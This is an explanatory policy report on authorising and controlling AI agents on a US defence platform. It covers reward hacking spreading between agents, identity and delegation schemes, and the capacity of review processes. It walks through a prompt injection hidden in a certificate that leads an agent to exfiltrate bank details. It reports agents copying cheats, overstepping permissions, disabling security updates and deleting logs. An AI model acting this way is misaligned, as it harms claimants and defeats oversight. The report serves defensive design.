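Models differ greatly in how readily they copy cheating, and their ranking changes between experiments. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite with earlier Claude models and different tricks. They trained small models to cheat and showed other agents the code those models wrote. After seeing ten examples of one trick, GPT-5.5 copied it 0.4% of the time,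 Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.7 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied another trick only 15% of the time. An official could not conclude from one such test that a model is immune.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents after removing the original cheat. On hard problems the cheating sometimes persisted, and in one set of chains it grew as the justifications in the code became more persuasive. Fewer cheats got through when an agent reviewed the code, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

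Ordinary mistakes spread in much the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a mistaken belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. Someone investigating an incorrect payment might therefore start with the wrong agent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how single agents respond to errors in their input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through a group. The predictions matched the observed ranking well (a correlation of 0.84), which suggests that assessors could learn something about a group without testing every combination. The experiments covered question-answering with three base models, so it is uncertain whether the method would work for agents that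 send emails and edit records.

Opinions and goals can spread as well. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told agents in groups of 50 what all the others thought and asked them to choose between two positions. An agent's chance of choosing the first position closely followed the formula

½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

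Here m is the current balance of opinion, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority and h is the model's own leaning. When β is large enough and h weak enough, a group that starts on one side can stay there even though its members lean the other way. De Marzo and colleagues warn that a few hostile agents could tip a group permanently, but their main illustration added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones.

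In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas that urged agents to pass them on, and introduced them into teams of six agents writing software together. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted a message about AI dominance that Gemini 3 Flash adopted. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

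Warnings were less reliable in Vaid's experiments. When the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a teammate warned them in the team chat. Agents may have given the warning less weight because it came from a teammate rather than the operator. The cheat also helped with the task, whereas devotion to whales distracted from it. A platform's operators can easily add a standing warning, but they shouldn't count on it to stop agents from copying a convenient shortcut.

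### How far office agents resemble these networks

The laboratory agents worked on linked tasks, and the researchers made sure the agents saw each other's output. In most of the uses officials have described for GenAI.mil, one person runs one agent to produce a draft. None of the described uses shows agents calling one another. A person who reads and corrects the draft also keeps one agent's errors from passing directly to another.

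Agents can still affect each other indirectly through shared files. In the benefits office, one agent might summarise a medical certificate and save the summary in the claimant's folder, which another agent might read a week later to draft the decision. If the first agent left out a diagnosis and no caseworker checked the summary against the certificate, the second would repeat the error, even though the two agents had never exchanged a message.

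Whether such errors spread or die out depends on how many agents read each one. Suppose that half of the agents that read a bad output repeat it. With six readers, as in Vaid's networks, each bad output leads to three more, and errors multiply until no new readers are left. If only one output in ten reaches another agent before a person checks it, each bad output leads to 0.05 more on average. The errors soon die out, and the total rises by about 5%, from 1.8 harmful actions a week to 1.9. Both the copying rate and the number of readers are assumptions, but the example shows why laboratory results don't transfer directly to an office where agents rarely share work.

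A heavily used file is the exception. If an agent writes a faulty summary into a handbook that thousands of other agents consult, that one mistake can cause errors in many of them. For the platforms described so far, this seems a more realistic danger than errors spreading through a chain of conversations between agents. Requiring a person to approve anything an agent adds to a widely shared library would be a fairly easy way to reduce it.

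There is little evidence from real deployments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one case in which undesired behaviour appears to have spread through a group of agents, but says it is "not yet clear" how strongly it spread. The agents that found the others' suggestions may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic also reports a lot of uncertainty about how interacting agents will behave at scale. There will be more reason for concern if office platforms start to let agents call one another or share memory.

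### Who accepts the total

US guidance accounts for the way risks add up. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011) divides risk management into three tiers: the organisation, its missions and business processes, and its information systems. Authorising officials make their decisions at the system tier. At the organisation tier, a "risk executive function" works out the organisation's overall risk from the combined risk of its systems and guides the authorising officials.

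NIST lets the head of an agency keep this function, delegate it or give it to a board. In current practice, a senior accountable official for risk management leads it, either the agency head or someone the head has chosen. NIST also says that clear accountability for accepting risk is essential. But calculating the total risk is different from accepting it, and SP 800-39 does not create an organisation-wide equivalent of the ATO, in which a named official signs to accept the total.

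Agencies have found it difficult even to work out their total risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2019). All but one had appointed a risk executive, but 11 had not fully established a way to assess agency-wide risk by adding up the risks of their systems. Several have since done so. The health department, for example, now collects information on cyber risks from across the department and scores it by a set method. The review did not include the Department of Defense, so it does not show how well that department adds up its own risks.

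Counting systems would not show the growth in the number of agents on GenAI.mil. If the department treats the platform as one system, it counts once whether it hosts 100 agents or half a million. In that case, the official who authorised the platform formally accepted the agents' combined risk as part of the risk of operating the whole system. That acceptance is informed only if the authorisation package included estimates of how heavily staff would use the agents and how many could fail together.

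Even that signature covers only one platform. The department also builds agents on other platforms, which may have different authorising officials. If several platforms used the same model, one fault in that model could cause harm under several authorisations at once. Each official might have accepted a tolerable share of the loss without anyone having accepted the total. The risk executive function is well placed to notice this, but it would need a list of the models each platform depends on as well as a list of systems.

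For a single platform, the official could write the total into the terms of the authorisation. The terms might set a maximum number of sessions a week for agents that can change records, and if use exceeded it, the decision would return to the official. They might also limit how many records all agents together may change before a person confirms that nothing is wrong. This would cap the damage from a shared fault, even if nobody had foreseen the fault or estimated its probability correctly.

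## Agent identity, permissions and delegated authority

A limit on the total number of records that agents may change works only if the platform can distinguish agents' changes from people's, which it often can't when agents use their users' logins. The limit also doesn't specify which records each agent should be able to access. Both problems belong to identity and access management, the part of security that establishes who is making a request and what they may do.

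### Two decisions called authorisation

An ATO authorises a whole system to run, often for years. In access control, however, authorisation means determining whether a principal may perform an action on a resource (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*). A principal is anyone or anything that can make a request, such as a caseworker, a program or an agent. Each time someone opens a file, software makes this decision by comparing the request with permissions set earlier.

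An ATO can therefore remain valid while an agent has far too much access. Suppose an assessor tests the benefits office's document store in March and confirms that caseworkers can open only their own team's claims. In June, a caseworker uses a tool already inside the authorisation boundary to build an agent. The agent needs access to one claim but gets access to all 300 of the team's claims. The store still enforces its permissions as the assessor found. An assessor can also test for least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the access its job requires, but this agent's access did not exist in March.

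Organisations can easily give ordinary office tools too much access. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

### An agent that uses a caseworker's login

Suppose a caseworker wants an AI agent to summarise the medical certificates in claim 4417. The caseworker's login gives access to 300 claims and allows sending email. To save time, the caseworker gives the agent the username and password.

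1. The agent signs in, and the store treats it as the caseworker.
2. It opens claim 4417 and reads the certificates. One contains a line in tiny print with instructions to collect the bank details from every other claim and email them to an outside address.
3. The model follows the line as though the caseworker had written it. The agent opens the other 299 claims and copies the details.
4. The agent sends the email from the caseworker's account.

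The log correctly records which account opened each claim and sent the email, and when, but not who was using the account. Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage Security, explains in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that you can't tell from such a log whether an employee or an agent acted, or whether the agent took an unexpected route. The log also doesn't record what the caseworker asked for. An investigator might notice that 299 claims in six minutes is too fast for a person to read, but one altered account number would look like normal work.

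This is unfair to an honest caseworker, who would struggle to prove that the agent sent the email. It also helps a dishonest one, who could blame the agent for a deliberate theft. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It adds that the resulting gaps in accountability matter most where an organisation must be able to prove who did something, as with payments and health records.

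The theft also illustrates what security specialists call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for the wrong person. The attacker had no access to the store, but the agent could open the other claims even though it had no legitimate reason to. Every access check succeeded because the store tested only whether the caseworker's account could open those claims.

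Insiders may also misuse an agent. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install security patches. An insider without IT privileges asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow this, so it deletes logs that the insider could not have deleted directly.

An agent can exceed its job without anyone trying to trick it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant that was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to change the permission itself instead of filing a request. If such an assistant uses a shared administrator account, the change goes through, and the log records only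 that account, not who wanted the access or who approved it.

### The same task with a separate identity

The office now repeats the task with an agent that has its own identity, a credential that lasts ten minutes and permissions for a single claim.

1. The office registers the agent under its own name. The agent has no access to claims until someone delegates it.
2. The caseworker signs in personally and asks for a summary of claim 4417. The login service checks that the caseworker may read the claim and displays what the agent would be able to do.
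3. When the caseworker confirms, the service issues a token, a signed digital pass. The token names the caseworker, the agent, the claim and two permitted actions, which are reading certificates and saving a draft.
4. The agent presents the token with each request. It reads the certificate with the hidden line and tries to open another claim.
5. The store refuses, because the token covers only claim 4417. The agent cannot send the email either.

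| | Caseworker's login | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | The caseworker | The agent, acting for the caseworker |
| Recorded task | None | Read the certificates in claim 4417 and save a draft |
| The other 299 claims | Opened | Refused, with the attempt recorded |
| Email to the attacker | Sent | Impossible with these rights |
| Use of a stolen credential | All 300 claims until the password changes | One claim for up to ten minutes |

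The refused request is also a useful warning, because an agent that asks for a claim outside its task may have misunderstood the task or been misled by an attacker. Staff can then find out which.

The prompt injection still worked in that the model followed the hidden instruction. An instruction to leave a diagnosis out of the summary would have done real damage, because the agent could carry it out using only the actions the token allows.

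The caseworker must give the confirmation personally. Biometric Update's article points out that the record is worthless if an agent can approve its own requests. For riskier requests, it recommends a check that the agent cannot complete, such as a tap on a physical device or a face scan.

Tokens also need protection, because an ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to make the agent prove that it holds a secret key linked to the token, so that a thief with only the token cannot use it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens.

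### What OAuth and SPIFFE do

The office could use OAuth for this arrangement. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting an application act for someone without giving it their password. The user approves a request, an authorisation server issues a token, and the service holding the data checks the token before it responds. Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth mainly handles delegation, although its full name is Open Authorization. The document store still needs its own rules for what the caseworker may do.

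A basic OAuth token might cover something as broad as "read documents". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can narrow it to one action on one resource, such as reading one claim. Another extension, Token Exchange, lets the agent act under its own name while recording whom it acts for. The benefits office example uses both ideas.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard that lets a running program prove which program it is. Software that implements it checks the program and issues it a cryptographic identity that other programs can verify, so nobody has to store a password for it. In the benefits office, SPIFFE could prove to the login service that the request came from the summarising agent, and OAuth could pass the caseworker's permission to the store.

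A SPIFFE identity belongs to running software, which is awkward for agents that users build from a paragraph of English. If a platform runs thousands of these agents inside one program, they could all share one identity. The platform would have to give each agent its own identity for anyone reading the log to tell them apart.

### An agent with several users

Suppose three people in the benefits office share an agent that answers questions in a group chat. All three see every answer, so the agent should have only the rights that all three hold.

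| Right | Caseworker | Trainee | Payments officer | Shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read claim forms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payment history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read medical certificates | Yes | No | No | No |
| Save draft letters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change bank details | No | No | Yes | No |

If U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the three users' rights and A is the set of rights the office is willing to give the agent, the agent's rights are

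A ∩ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ U₃

Here the agent can read claim forms and payment histories, provided A includes both. If it could also read medical certificates, the trainee could learn a claimant's diagnosis by asking the agent. The agent would again be a confused deputy, even if the trainee meant no harm.

Under this rule, each new member of the group can only reduce the agent's rights, so a large team's agent may end up too restricted to be useful. Managers might then be tempted to give everyone wider access. In private conversations, the office can instead follow Australia's recommendation and limit the agent to what both it and the current user are allowed to do. The caseworker, but not the trainee, could then ask about certificates, as long as the agent carries no memory from one conversation into the other.

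It is still unclear whose permissions a shared agent uses on GenAI.mil. If it uses its builder's permissions, an officer who connects an agent to restricted files and then shares the agent would in effect be sharing the files.

### Delegation from one agent to another

An agent may also pass part of a task to a second agent, which may pass some of it to a third. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, argue that OAuth copes poorly with such chains. Each step needs another nested token, and nobody can change a token's contents after the server has issued it. Their model treats delegation as a contract with conditions and distinguishes six types:

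- **Full:** the agent may do everything the person can.
- **Scoped:** the agent may use only some of the person's rights.
- **Conditional:** the rights apply only in certain circumstances, such as inside the office network.
- **Temporal:** the rights apply only for a set time.
- **Depth-bounded:** agents may pass the rights on at most K times, so K = 0 forbids any further delegation.
- **Group:** several people must approve the delegation.

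An organisation can combine these. The ten-minute token for claim 4417 is both scoped and temporal.

Instead of fixing all the rights in tokens, the model keeps a live record of who has delegated to whom and consults it at each request. Its basic rule for viewing a folder is

V′ = V ∪ (S ∩ D)

V is the set of people who may view the folder. S is the set of agents with an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. D is the set of agents to which someone in V has delegated authority, directly or through other agents. V′ is the set of all people and agents that may view the folder.

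In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can view the folder because it has both this delegation and a session in the engineering department. It loses access when the hour ends, or earlier if someone closes its session. Bob's own access doesn't change.

Under the rule, an agent can view a folder only if a chain of delegation leads back to a person who may view it. The rule is less suitable for shared agents, because an agent enters D as soon as any one viewer delegates to it. If the caseworker and the trainee both delegated to the same agent, the basic rule would let it read medical certificates whichever of them was asking. The office would need an extra condition or a separate agent for each user. Group delegation would not solve this, because it sets how many people must approve a delegation, not whose rights limit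 it.

Ibrahim and Li support the model with formal proofs and speed tests on synthetic permission data. Deciding how much access each agent should have is the harder practical task, and they leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower scope.

### The six agencies' guidance

The guidance that the six cyber agencies published on 30 April 2026 covers more than permissions. It describes five kinds of risk and illustrates each with an invented scenario. Two of the agencies are American, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

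| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | Attackers compromise a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | Staff set the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on permission checks from start-up, which lets attackers reach account functions and then billing |
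| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its designers did not intend, or someone manipulates it | The patching agent deletes firewall logs for an insider |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread faults | Agents hand tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who or what caused an outcome | Several agents process a payment, and scattered logs do not reveal which one made the mistake |

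In the purchasing scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment. The payments appeared in the log under a trusted name, which delayed detection. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. High-impact actions should require credentials issued for that action, and software should check the agent's authority at every request. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log; these two measures would have stopped the patching agent.

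The agencies' recommendation that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes looks weaker. Models tend to share mistakes, so three agents that agree may provide little more assurance than one.

The guidance's strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NSA encouraged defence organisations to review the guidance (NSA, 2026), but its parent department, the Department of Defense, had given staff Agent Designer seven weeks earlier on a platform that accepts sensitive but unclassified information. The guidance is not binding, and a person who checks a draft can keep the risk low even when the source material is sensitive, but the department's practice is still hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the advice.

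### NIST's identity project and the intelligence agencies

NIST is trying to turn such advice into working designs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The project would start with agents inside an organisation and leave unknown agents from outside for later.

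Booth and colleagues devoted much of the concept paper to questions, including how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has combined, and whether its users may see the result. Restricting a shared agent to the permissions all its users share does not settle this, because every user might be allowed to read each source but not the conclusion the agent draws from them.

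The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). FedScoop's opinion piece reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in DevSecOps, where teams build, secure and run software through automated pipelines. DevSecOps is a sensible place to start because software teams already record and review changes, but it is quite different from an office where people without programming skills build agents in an afternoon.

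NIST followed this on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary of them, every agent should have a separate identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Agents should not be able to alter the record of their actions. Preventing a confused deputy requires several of the principles together. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

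The practice guide, with tested designs and build instructions, has not yet been published, and NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". For now, an authorising official can require an agency to follow NIST's principles but cannot point to a finished NIST design that follows them.

The problem is harder when agents work across government agencies. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said on 10 August that the government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that his office planned to start testing identity tools in live operations that autumn. The article compares what the government needs to a digital birth certificate for each agent.

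Cossa described a conflict between letting agents work independently and zero trust, a security approach that checks every request, even those from inside the network. Agencies had spent years reducing access to the minimum, and now wanted to give agents all the access they needed to work on their own. A common identity system would let one agency recognise another's agent and know who was responsible for it, but the receiving agency would still have to decide what the agent could see.

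### How often a person should approve

Federal officials disagree about how closely people should supervise agents. At a conference on 21 October, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. He also said he would not give an agent his own privileges.

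The two positions may be closer than they sound, because "in the loop" can mean approving every action or supervising the work and stopping it when necessary. Users who are asked to approve every action can start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this problem to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one out of irritation. One possible remedy is for the user to approve a planned set of actions in advance.

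The six agencies take a middle course. They want human approval where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. The benefits office could let its agent read the certificates in claim 4417 without asking but require a caseworker's approval for any change to bank details. This seems better than either extreme, because the caseworker would get few enough requests to read each one properly.

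### Permitted actions can still be bad ones

Narrow permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but it can still cause harm through actions it is permitted to take. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because installing them would require a restart. If managing updates is part of the agent's job, it needs some control over them. Even if the agent had its own identity, a valid short-lived credential and a complete log, the system would still be exposed to attack.

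Even with access to only one claim for ten minutes, the agent that summarises certificates can misread a doctor's note and lead a caseworker to refuse a valid claim. The office would have to look for such errors by comparing a sample of summaries with the original certificates, much as a supervisor checks a new caseworker's work.

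## How many agents officials can review and what can be automated

Every check on an agent takes staff time, including comparing its summaries with the original certificates. The most thorough arrangement would give each agent its own ATO, with its own security plan, assessment and signature, so that an official would know what the agent could do before accepting its risk. But approvals are slow, and few people have the authority to grant them.

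### How long an approval takes

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for approval times and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. Estimates vary widely. One puts the federal average at 210 days. Cameron Stanley, head of the Department of Defense's AI office, said the department's process can take up to two years, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Carroll also cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which found timelines of up to 36 months.

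These figures are hard to compare because people measure from different starting points. Program managers count from when the contract is awarded, contractors from when they receive clear requirements, and authorising officials from when they receive a complete package. Suppose the benefits office signs a contract in January, the contractor gets clear requirements in July, the package is complete the following March and the official signs in May. The approval took 16 months by the program manager's count, ten by the contractor's and two by the official's.

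The two longest figures are also maximums, and neither comes from a representative sample. Stanley gave his figure while describing a pilot meant to shorten the process. Together the estimates suggest that a first approval often takes many months, but they are too weak to be used to measure how much time a reform has saved.

The firm's survey is more useful for showing where the time goes. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to a portal. Respondents whose projects ran beyond a year partly blamed official expectations that were unclear or hard to find. Practitioners similarly told Carroll that programmes seeking a first ATO often spend months finding the right official and learning the requirements before the formal process starts. Faster software testing would not shorten that stage.

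The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 may lead to better data. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials who handle cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Carroll adds that the department must justify delays in writing and report regularly to Congress on its decisions and denials.

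### The shortage of officials

An authorising official in the military is often a general or a civilian of similar rank. Carroll finds that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems, with only a handful of staff. An official who spent all 1,700 working hours in a year on 300 systems would have less than six hours for each. Contractors can carry out assessments, but they cannot accept the risk, so hiring more of them does not shorten the wait for the official's signature. At least one programme faced a backlog of more than a year.

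Officials also have little reason to hurry. If a system they approved suffers a breach, they may be blamed, whereas asking for more documents carries no such risk. They don't pay for the extra work, and before section 1521 nobody could hold them to account for delay. Carroll says that officials who know little about a system tend to judge it by its paperwork, so a package that looks familiar passes more easily, however secure the system is.

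Programmes respond by looking for any official willing to take them on, which practitioners call "authorizing official shopping". Some of this is innocent, because the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, each responsible for a different area, and the military has no central directory of them. But programmes also benefit from finding an official who seems to demand less. Carroll gives no figures on how often this happens or whether the systems approved this way are less secure.

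She recommends publishing each official's area of authority and the controls that official considers critical. This would help programmes find the right official, but it would also help them find the most lenient one unless every official treated the same controls as critical. Agents would make it even easier to seek out a lenient official, because a team refused permission for an agent on one platform could rebuild it in an afternoon on another, under a different official.

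### The arithmetic of reviewing every agent

Users of GenAI.mil built about 103,000 agents in five weeks, or about 2,900 a day. The table shows how many people it would take to review them, assuming each reviewer works 1,700 hours a year.

| Review time per agent | Person-years to review 103,000 agents | Reviewers needed to keep up with that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 53 |
| 1 hour | 61 | 630 |
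| 8 hours | 485 | About 5,000 |
| 40 hours | 2,424 | About 25,000 |

The last column probably overstates the need, because many people may have built an agent in the first weeks just to try the tool. The middle column suggests that the department could staff a short review, since sixty people working for a year is a small commitment for a department with more than three million potential users. In an hour, a reviewer could read an agent's instructions, check which files and tools it can reach, and try a few attacks. A 40-hour review is closer to a conventional assessment, and the assessor in Carroll's fictional drone programme has one to two weeks.

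Signatures are a tighter limit because only authorising officials can give them. One official who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have about ten seconds for each of that day's 2,900 agents. Two dozen officials sharing the work would have about four minutes per agent. A separate ATO for every agent is therefore impractical unless officials sign for agents they know almost nothing about.

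Recruiting suitable reviewers would also be hard. According to Carroll, FedRAMP has named hiring and keeping enough staff as its greatest risk. Staff shortages also made Rudolf Rojas doubt that a person could be involved at every step. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let agents run without a person only where an agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone between them and the outside.

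### What software does and what officials still decide

The Army launched Project Gatekeeper on 23 October to speed up reviews of commercial software. Vendors submit code or containerised applications, which the system tests in an isolated environment. It scans them for flaws, checks them against security requirements, suggests fixes and produces standard documents for the ATO package. The Army said Gatekeeper can cut evaluation "from months to minutes", according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. Some vendors previously waited six to eight months or longer.

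Gatekeeper automates the handling of evidence, but authorising officials still make the final decision on risk. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said at a September conference covered by MeriTalk that vendors must also find an Army unit or office that wants their product.

The Department of Defense is also piloting AI agents that do compliance tasks and write the required documents. Stanley hopes this will speed up approvals, but GovCIO reports no results from the pilot.

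Two other schemes existed by September 2025. In the Marine Corps, the authorising official approves a package within 24 hours, according to a team leader quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Government Leaders Discuss Using AI to Streamline ATO Review*. The intelligence agencies have what their chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, calls an "espresso ATO", in which software with a minimum set of controls automatically qualifies for authorisation. At the time, staff still checked the controls by hand, and Cossa hoped to automate the check within a year.

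According to ExecutiveGov, Dave McKeown, then the Pentagon's chief information security officer, expected vendors to submit a list of their software's components and proof of secure development practices, so that AI could check the software and grant the authority to operate. Letting AI grant the authority itself would conflict with the rule that a federal official must accept the risk. An official could approve the criteria in advance and let software apply them, but would then be accepting the risk of everything that met them.

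### What the reported results measure

The most specific result comes from Army Cyber Command. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026) reports that an automated pipeline cut approval time from seven months to an average of two hours. The tests take about five minutes. Software that passes all of them counts as secure enough for most Army systems, at any classification level.

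Wills wrote the article for the command that built the pipeline, and doesn't state how many applications the average covers or how many failed. The Marine Corps' figure of 24 hours covers only the decision on a package, which may have taken months to prepare. Carroll finds that nearly every claim of dramatic acceleration concerns programmes that had already built automated pipelines and established a relationship with an official. A company seeking its first approval may benefit much less.

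Automated checks could be better as well as faster, because they apply the same tests every time, but these published results all measure only speed. They don't show how many serious flaws the checks missed, or whether the approved software had fewer security failures than software that went through the slower process.

Testing agents at the same rate would take little computing power. At five minutes each, 2,900 agents a day would need about 240 machine-hours, which ten machines running around the clock could provide. But Gatekeeper and the Cyber Command pipeline test software that vendors and developers submit, while many agents consist mainly of a paragraph of instructions. A useful automatic test would have to list everything the agent can reach, compare that list with the agent's stated purpose and try to make the agent misbehave.

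Carroll's main proposal comes closer to this. Systems would have to meet a short list of critical controls, and AI "red teams" would then attack them continuously, looking for weaknesses as a hostile hacker would. This testing would replace the rest of the checklist. Programmes would budget for it, and scarce human experts would oversee the red teams instead of assessing every system themselves. The approach suits agents because it tests how they behave. However, as with CAISI's hijacking tests, a red team that tried only familiar attacks could give false reassurance. Carroll has not tested the proposal and rates it as hard to carry out.

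### Errors in automated review

One objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without checking it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 103,000 agents is dangerous, and an automated check catches 90% of the dangerous agents but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous agents | Safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 103 | 102,897 |
| Flagged for a person to review | 93 | 5,145 |
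| Passed without human review | 10 | 97,752 |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate how automation could help and where it might fail. Reviewing each flagged agent for an hour would take about three person-years instead of 61. But reviewers would see about 55 false alarms for every dangerous agent, and might start dismissing the warnings. Nobody would review the ten dangerous agents that passed, and an official who trusted the results would have no reason to look for them.

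A second AI check on the agents that passed might help. If it also caught 90% of dangerous agents and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about one of the ten would remain. But language models often make the same mistakes, and if the second model missed half of the ten for this reason, five would remain. A person could estimate how often both models fail by examining a random sample of the agents that passed both checks, which would take little work.

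Chiulli said that under Gatekeeper, vendors would use their own access to commercial AI models to analyse their code. If they can also choose the model, they could try several and submit the most favourable result, which would be an automated form of shopping for a lenient official. The Army could prevent this by running a final test with a model it chose.

Automated assessment also collects a lot of information about systems' weaknesses. Carroll proposes an AI agent that would gather new assessment reports from repositories across the government and pass them to the red teams. If someone found a flaw in a shared cloud service, each system that uses the service could quickly be tested for it. But anyone who broke into the agent might learn the weaknesses of many systems at once.

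Carroll recognises this danger. Her suggested safeguards include hiding the names of systems and units, having a person check any data that leaves the store, and permanently excluding nuclear command systems. She would start with low-impact, unclassified systems, which is sensible. However, hiding an unusual system's name offers limited protection if its technical details identify it anyway.

### Slow approval as a risk

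Carroll replies that the present system already runs similar risks. Assessors who don't understand a technology rely on checklists, much as they might rely on an AI tool's assessment. Delay can also leave people with software that is less safe than its replacement. Wills describes a COVID-19 contact-tracing app that spent six months in security review because one line of code had changed. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that long approvals make it harder for the company to bring its more secure designs to government clouds.

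MeriTalk's *OMB Says Compliance Still Slows AI Cyber Deployment* reports that an FBI official cited industry data showing that the quickest intrusions now go from first access to data theft in minutes, down from days. A defensive tool cannot help against such attacks while it waits months for approval.

This argument is strongest for security repairs and defensive tools, because the system they would improve stays exposed while they await approval. It is weaker for an agent that does work staff can already do by hand. If the benefits office waits a month for an agent that drafts letters, caseworkers lose time, but claimants' files are no less secure.

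Authorisation can be made faster without being made weaker. NIST attributes delay to organisations that treat its framework as a checklist. Carroll explains that NIST intended organisations to tailor its catalogue of more than 1,000 controls to each mission. She finds that authorising officials often care about only some of the controls but rarely write down which ones, so programmes guess or try to satisfy them all. Publishing a list of critical controls might save more time than using software to fill in unnecessary forms faster. However, it would not increase the number of officials, so NIST's explanation accounts for only part of the delay.

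### The state of reform

In early 2026, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told agencies he wanted a "comprehensive redesign" of how they authorise systems, to make the process agile and suited to cloud services and AI. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* reports that this was one of a dozen priorities, which an anonymous agency executive considered too many for one year.

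In July, Nick Polk, who leads OMB's work on federal cybersecurity, said the office was still trying to remove compliance bottlenecks. Barbaccia was due to leave government at the end of August (Robles, *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles*, 2026). By October, the council of federal security chiefs had set up a working group to develop repeatable approaches to human oversight and risk decisions for AI (ExecutiveGov, *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities*, 2026). None of these announcements included a new approval procedure or a date for one.

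In September 2025 the Department of Defense announced its own reform, a new approach to cyber risk that emphasises automation and critical controls. In June 2026 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department expected to change the RMF and the ATO process later in the year, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*.

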